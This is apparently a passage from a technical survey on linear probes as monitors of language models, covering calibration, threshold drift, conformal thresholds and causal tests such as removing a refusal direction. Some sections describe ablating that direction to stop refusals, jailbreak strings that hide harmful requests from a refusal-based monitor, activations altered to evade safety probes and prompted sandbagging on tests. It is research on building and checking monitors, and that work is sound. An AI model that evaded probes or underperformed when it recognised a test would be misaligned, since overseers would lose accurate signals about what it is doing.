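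The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* were trained on 800 statements, with activations of up to 4,096 coordinates. For a question about p-values, one probe assigned the wrong answer a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling made these probabilities less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

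*Cosine Misleads* shows that accurate probes can still give poor probabilities. Its probes predicted the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions from activations with 2,048 coordinates. In all five models, the probe at the answer position beat its random-label control by more than 25 percentage points in accuracy. But three of the five probes had a worse log loss than the 1.267 they would have had by always predicting the overall frequencies of the four answers.

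| Model | Probe accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1% | 1.151 |
| N-LVR | 66.0% | 1.307 |
| D-LVR | 64.9% | 1.122 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% | 1.954 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% | 1.935 |

Uncertain predictions may explain N-LVR's result, as the paper says, but they can't explain the last two rows, because giving every answer a probability of 25% would yield a log loss of only 1.386. When the P-LVR-2 probe was right, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 25%, so its log loss on each of those questions was at most 1.386. Its log loss on the questions it got wrong must therefore have averaged at least 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8% for the right answer.

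The paper also uses log loss to calculate a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the answers, and the bound is zero for these three models. But the activations do contain such information, because the probes are right more often than the 37% achieved by always choosing the most common answer. Rescaling the probabilities on separate data might have raised the bound above zero.

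### Calibration errors in recent probes

Across four models and four writing styles, the medical probes had an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. The paper treats 0.05 as the limit for good calibration, and only one of the 16 combinations met it after Platt scaling. That limit is too strict for this test because each ECE came from only about 100 statements split into ten bins. With so few statements, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would give an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The original 0.341 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may account for much of the 0.135 that remained after Platt scaling.

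More complex probes are not consistently better or worse calibrated than simpler ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per subject to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Small neural networks had substantially higher calibration error than logistic regression in every subject, which the paper attributes to overfitting. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a neural network probe had a lower ECE than a linear one before recalibration (0.125 against 0.141) and after (0.039 against 0.072). Before recalibration, though, the linear probe had a slightly better Brier score (0.198 against 0.202).

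Probe scores can also be too low as well as too high. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated how likely a conversation was to be high-stakes, as judged by GPT-4o, and that the size of the error varied between datasets. A correction fitted on one dataset may therefore be wrong for the next. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports this problem with a probe that predicts whether a model's answers are correct. The probe's ranking of answers transferred to a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not.

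### How accuracy can collapse while the ranking survives

A threshold fails to transfer when the scores shift. Suppose every activation in the new data is shifted by the same vector $v$, perhaps because the texts have a different format. Every score of a linear probe with weights $w$ then changes by $w^\top v$. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold is now off by $w^\top v$.

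For example, suppose the negatives' scores are normally distributed around 0 and the positives' around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 is best for balanced data. In the new data, all scores are 2 higher.

| | Original data, threshold 1 | New data, threshold 1 | New data, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84.1% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
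| Accuracy | 84.1% | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the threshold would fully restore the probe's performance, but someone who saw only the 57.9% accuracy might conclude that the probe had learned nothing general.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, using a difference-of-means probe for violations of written rules. They calibrated the probe in each of 20 areas of regulation and tested each calibration in the other 19.

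| Measure | Same area | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| False-alarm rate of a 5% threshold | 5% | median 7%, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile |
| Accuracy | 0.903 | 0.880 on average, 0.556 in the worst cases |

No pair of areas had an AUROC below 0.79. If the scores in both classes were normal with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.79 would allow an accuracy of about 0.72, so a badly placed threshold probably explains much of the fall in accuracy to 0.556. The problem is barely visible in the averages, and an operator who moved the probe to a new area wouldn't know in advance whether accuracy would be poor there.

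The best threshold can also vary widely between writing styles with little effect on accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that worked best for the medical probe was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on informal language. Choosing the best threshold for each style, on the test data itself, raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points over a fixed 0.5. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so even large changes to the threshold reclassified few statements.

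Sometimes a different mix of classes moves the best threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. The threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA. But 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.98, and a very low threshold would score best even if the probe's scores had not drifted. The deepset dataset is better evidence of drift, because only 37% of its prompts are malicious and the fixed threshold still lowered F1 by 8 points.

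*Latent Undertow* (2026), which tests probes on 29 left-out datasets, argues for reporting accuracy at a fixed threshold. An operator with no labelled data from a new source can't choose a new threshold for it, so tuning one for each dataset would test the probe together with a calibration procedure that the operator doesn't have. This is a good reason to report fixed-threshold accuracy for a claim about immediate use, but a claim about what the probe can distinguish also needs the AUROC.

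AUROC on the new data also indicates whether a new threshold could help. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on one safety benchmark produced a rate of up to 79.5% on another. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to about 5%, although the paper used the same harmless examples to set and check it. But AUROC on the new benchmark was only 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark. At the same false-alarm rate, those probes detected far more than the old probe could with any new threshold.

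Even after a successful reset, accuracy may barely exceed that of always giving the most common answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed whether a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven tests where 13% to 29% of the examples were positive, accuracy averaged 23 points below what the best threshold would give, and resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. However, the best threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76, so the probe carried some information, but accuracy could hardly reflect it because most examples were negative.

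### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Developers often set thresholds on curated instructions because these are easy to obtain. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond AUROC* whether such thresholds work on real users' prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, then measured the rate on 500 harmless prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Their detectors included a linear probe and MTK, which compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of reference prompts.

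Across four language models, MTK's false-alarm rate on the real prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, and the linear probe's from 12.4% to 19.8%. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the rate to about 9%. A larger calibration set from the same source would not have solved the problem. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, that threshold produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold. Both detectors had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may be why Dolly prompts got unusually low scores and the thresholds were too low.

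Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms close to or below the target, but also reduced detection. The table shows the linear probe's average detection rate over twelve groups of harmful prompts.

| Language model | False alarms on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
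| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The original detection rates therefore depended on more false alarms than the operator had allowed. A threshold error can inflate published results in the same way. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting the threshold lowered the probe's reported detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

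The detectors also missed most of the prompts in some of the twelve groups, which the average over groups did not show. For one group, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3 but detected 0.2% of the prompts at the reset threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four models, and in 11 of the 16 combinations at least one sizeable group had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

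Some of these misses are less stable than others. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of the same group at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The group's scores were bunched just below the threshold, so a slightly different calibration sample could have led MTK to detect the whole group. A detection rate at a single threshold should therefore come with the rates at nearby thresholds.

### Conformal and learn-then-test thresholds

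Conformal methods set a threshold from the ranks of calibration scores, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Take $m$ harmless calibration texts and one new harmless text. If all $m+1$ are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. Ignoring ties, the probability that it exceeds the $k$-th highest calibration score is

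$$\frac{k}{m+1}.$$

With 199 calibration texts, setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score gives an average false-alarm rate of 10/200, or 5%. The average is over possible calibration sets, so any one threshold's actual rate may be higher or lower. Nineteen texts are enough for an average of 5%, but Gao needed 59 harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a particular threshold's false-alarm rate was below 5%.

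Learn-then-test methods also give a guarantee about the particular threshold, and they can cover several error rates together. The researcher lists candidate thresholds and keeps only those for which the calibration data reject, with a correction for the number of tests, the possibility that a target is missed. For a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$, a minimum detection rate $\beta$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$, the set $\hat\Lambda$ of surviving thresholds satisfies

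$$P\big(F(h) \le \alpha \text{ and } D(h) \ge \beta \text{ for all } h \in \hat\Lambda\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If no candidate survives, the method returns no threshold.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method on a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. They ran it 14 times with different divisions of the tasks and compared it with a conformal threshold based on each successful attempt's highest score.

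| Share of runs that met the false-alarm target | Learn-then-test | Conformal |
|---|---|---|
| New attempts at tasks used for calibration | 100% | 57% to 71% |
| Tasks not used for calibration | 40% to 86% | at most 21% |

The comparison favours learn-then-test more than it should. For false-alarm targets of 15% to 50%, learn-then-test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, and the table leaves those runs out, while the conformal method had to return a threshold every time. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average, so it is expected that some runs missed the target on familiar tasks. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is more serious and affects both methods. Those tasks are not exchangeable with the calibration tasks, so neither guarantee applies.

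The same assumption fails when an operator calibrates on curated prompts and then monitors real users, even if the statistics are careful. A threshold can also miss its target on a test set built the same way as the calibration data, as happened with Gao's last-token probe on AgentDojo.

An operator can often set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate using unlabelled real traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the share of all traffic that a threshold flags differs from its false-alarm rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The operator can therefore set the threshold to flag, for example, 1% of recent traffic, and adjust it as the scores drift. This stops working if harmful requests become common, because their high scores push the threshold up. Measuring how many harmful conversations the probe catches still requires labelled harmful examples.

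## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can do well on all the measures described so far even if the information it reads has no effect on what the model does. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure whether its behaviour changes.

### Information the task never required

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks encode properties that can't help them with their training task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks on ordinary pairs of sentences and others on the same number of pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help tell the three answers apart. They then probed both groups for tense, using sentences in past and present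 tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their LSTM designs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property constant in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a simpler experiment, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe detected which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors kept less of this useless information, so training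 may not remove it when a network has spare capacity.

### Removing a direction and adding it

The simplest intervention removes the probe direction by projection. If $\hat w$ is the direction scaled to length 1, every activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (\hat w^\top h)\,\hat w.$$

With $\hat w = (1, 0)$, the activation (2, 7) becomes (0, 7). The probe now gives every text the same score, and the model continues its computation from the altered activations. The opposite intervention, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction $v$:

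$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Removing the component along the probe's direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and steering tests whether adding more of it is enough to produce the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that decoding and steering together are a stricter test than either alone.

Removing one direction rarely removes everything a probe could read, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the removal. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, projected out the probe's directions, and trained a new probe on what remained, until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

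| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

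A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it far more than removing random directions did. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's activations have 768 coordinates and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything.

The result for phrases applies only to the last step, from the final activations to the predicted word. BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. In this test, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

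### Controls for an intervention

Any change to the activations can disrupt a model, so a change in behaviour means little without a comparison to random directions. A control for removal should remove the same number of random directions, and a control for steering should add a random vector of the same length. Even these controls can be too weak, because a single random direction among thousands of coordinates contains very little of the variation in the activations. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang also removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe direction. The model lost at most 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy, so the damage from removing some of the probe directions was not just due to the amount of variation lost.

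Researchers should also intervene at other layers. When Jiang tested how Pythia-160M tracks nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers. Removing the probe direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it reduced accuracy by 30.2 points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a more extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. Probe accuracy on the full activations was saturated at every layer, but a single-layer intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

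The third control is to measure unrelated abilities. If a model stops deceiving users but also stops writing coherent sentences, the intervention has shown little about deception.

It also helps to predict whether an intervention will raise or lower accuracy before running it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which a language model's accuracy falls below chance. A probe direction separated repeated from non-repeated cases, so it might have caused the errors, in which case removing it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers subtracted four times as much. The model's behaviour was sensitive to the direction, but removing it did not have the effect the hypothesis predicted.

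### The refusal direction

The best-known positive case is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

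Other abilities changed little. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions on misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics the models refuse to discuss.

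The experiment is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show that accurate probes usually find such directions. Arditi and colleagues took a candidate direction from each layer and token position, then chose one by its effects on the model's behaviour on separate validation examples, not by how well it separated harmful from harmless text.

Steering also doesn't establish what a direction means. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and others later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and Wollschläger and others found families of directions that can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*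 (2026). Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it refused.

### Evaluation awareness: good decoding, almost no steering

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, got a very different result. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell test prompts from real use. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but they continued with one that scored 0.816 because it worked better on other datasets. A random direction scored 0.517, and a classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584. Other differences in format could still explain part of the probe's higher score.

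They then told the model to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. If the model was underperforming because it recognised a test, steering it towards "real use" might restore its accuracy. They measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

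They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

| Intervention | Recovery | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe directions | under 5% | under 18% |
| Best SAE feature | 25% | 26% |
| SAE feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% | 25% |
| Sentence added to the prompt about being in real use | 83% | 51% |

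Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when the model underperforms, it does not use the representation their probes found. This is plausible, but the experiment can't settle it, because they prompted the model to answer badly and it could have done so whether or not it recognised a test. The steering may also have been too weak. They multiplied normalised vectors by 0.5 or 1.0, which could be a small change compared with the difference between test prompts and real ones. Reporting how much the steering changed the probe's score would have helped to rule this out.

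A different probe direction might have worked. Noël built evaluation-awareness directions from several wordings of the same contrast, and directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. A failure with one direction is therefore weak evidence that the others would fail.

The SAE results are also ambiguous. Features related to testing, deception or multiple-choice answers were among the most effective, but the emoticon feature did nearly as well as the best of them. So some of the recovery may come from disrupting the instruction to answer badly rather than from changing a belief about being tested. Adding the sentence showed that the lost accuracy was recoverable, but the sentence may have worked as a new instruction.

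### When removal leaves the information in place

A projection removes what one probe reads, which may not be all the information about the property. Jiang illustrates this with a bit $y$ that a model writes into two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$. If a probe uses only the first coordinate, projection removes that coordinate and the probe stops working, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's behaviour collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second, even though $y$ is still present in both cases.

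Training a new probe on the altered activations tests whether removing the probe direction also removed the information. In small networks that track brackets, bit strings or permutations, the new probes matched the original accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a negligible loss of performance shows whether the model needed the information. That is right about need, but if removing the probe direction does much more damage than removing comparable random directions, the model must have been using something along it. A negligible loss is harder to interpret, because the model could have been using another copy of the information.

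Repeated removal changed the conclusion for two of the tasks. Removing one direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. When directions were removed until linear probes were near chance or 100 directions were gone, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one network, however, new probes scored only 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved its task well. It may have kept the information in a non-linear form that linear probes can't read.

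Later layers can also recover a property that has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers had made the property linearly readable again, perhaps from non-linear traces or from neighbouring words. Steering, by contrast, can overstate the model's use of a property. Makelov and others, whose work Jiang discusses, found that an intervention can produce the expected change by activating a parallel pathway that the model does not normally use.

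### When removal takes too much

Probe directions can include correlated features, and projection removes those as well. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive and never uses the second, which represents the property a researcher wants to remove. The probe for that property has learned the direction (1, 2), because the two coordinates were correlated in its training data. Projection then gives

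$$(1, 3) \to (-0.4,\ 0.2), \qquad (1, -3) \to (2, -1).$$

Both activations originally led to "yes". Now the first leads to "no", so the classifier's answer depends on a property it had ignored. A researcher who saw the change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had always used the property.

Kumar and colleagues produced this error in trained networks. They built classifiers that could not have learned to use a property, because it had the same value in all their training examples. For a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences, the property was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Repeatedly removing the property should not have harmed these classifiers. But whenever the property was correlated with the task in the data used for removal, the contradiction classifier fell to chance, and classifiers for two Twitter datasets fell below 60% accuracy. Stopping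 early did not reliably prevent the harm. In a synthetic task, a classifier that had ignored sentence length was already sensitive to it by the time its accuracy began to fall.

Amnesic probing would indicate that all these classifiers used the property. As a partial safeguard, Elazar and colleagues give the model back the property's true value after removing it, and retrain the final step. For part of speech, word accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so losing that property was enough to explain the damage, although the retraining itself added a few points. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. It also helps to remove the property using data in which it is uncorrelated with the task, but this did not prevent an eventual collapse in the synthetic task.

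A direction that affects behaviour can also contain parts the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe's direction in Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. They compared the features with the largest probe weights to those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% were in both groups. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only in the first group changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown.

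The common features had a larger effect partly because the researchers selected them for their influence on the answer. The way the answers changed is more informative. When the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly on 800 statements, removing common features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. The features influenced which answer the model gave, but removing them did not make it more honest.

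### Do these directions follow the model's preferred answer?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that many directions labelled "correctness", "safety" or "bias" actually follow the model's own preference among answers. A model can reach the same answer through many texts. All the texts that lead to one answer form its basin, and their total probability is the basin's mass, $m(a)$. If a model answers 42 with probability 0.7, 48 with probability 0.2 and 36 with probability 0.1, those probabilities are the masses of the three basins.

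The hypothesis has two parts. Before the model answers, a direction in the activations follows how concentrated its preferences are, measured by

$$C = \sum_a m(a)^2,$$

which is 0.54 in the example. After an answer, another direction follows that answer's mass. Since models usually prefer correct answers, a probe for mass would look like a probe for correctness.

To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Some probes were trained on pairs where the model strongly preferred the right answer, and others on pairs where it strongly preferred the wrong one. They tested both kinds of probe on the same new questions, using four models and three datasets. In all 12 combinations, probes trained on pairs where the model preferred the right answer chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average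 log-probability per token. Probes trained on the other pairs did worse than this baseline.

This shows that preference can dominate what a probe learns, but it doesn't show that correctness has no direction of its own. In each condition, the correctness label matches either the model's preference or its exact opposite, so the training data can't separate the two. Jayabahu's probe trained only on conversations with allies had the same problem, but a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the truth even when the model lied. Truth and preference can therefore be decoded separately, at least when the prompt states the truth. The corresponding test for correctness would train a probe on equal numbers of questions where the model prefers the right answer and questions where it prefers the wrong one.

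In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the correct answer to 78.0% of new science questions, compared with 50.0% for the log-probability baseline. A probe can therefore score well on correctness without being trained on any correct answers.

The steering evidence is narrower. In Gemma-3-4B, adding a vector built to favour correct answers helped whichever answer the model already preferred, including wrong ones. Yu and colleagues showed this reversal on two datasets but only one model, and most of their experiments used fixed answer choices. The hypothesis is a good explanation of why many correctness probes can succeed, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it applies to every safety probe. It does suggest reporting a probe's score separately for cases where the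 model prefers the wrong or unsafe answer, because a monitor that follows preference would fail in those cases.

### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

A developer who uses a probe to flag requests for cyberattacks needs its scores to be high when requests are harmful, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. For this purpose, the probe's detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate, measured on data like those it will be applied to, is more relevant than a steering experiment.

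A direction with a strong causal role can even be a worse monitor. Arditi and colleagues ended harmful requests to a small Qwen model with a string of text designed to prevent refusal. Activations along the refusal direction then closely resembled those for harmless requests, but they stayed high with a random string of the same length. A monitor reading that direction would miss the attack for the same reason the model complies. A probe for harmfulness might still catch it, because *Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and others in which models could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed refusal.

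The barometer argument holds only while the correlation persists. New kinds of text can break the correlation, and so can pressure to lower the probe's score. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Bailey and others in which altered activations evaded safety probes while the model still produced the harmful output. Training a model against a probe carries a similar risk, because if the behaviour doesn't depend on what the probe reads, training can lower the score without changing the behaviour.

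Causal evidence that a model depends on the direction a probe reads gives some protection against the probe failing, because the model can't suppress that direction without affecting its behaviour. But the model may have other copies of the information or learn to use another direction. A developer who relies on a probe as an alarm therefore needs to keep testing it on newly labelled cases, especially after retraining the model or discovering a new attack. Showing that a model underperforms because it recognises a test also requires an intervention, since correct predictions alone can't establish the cause.
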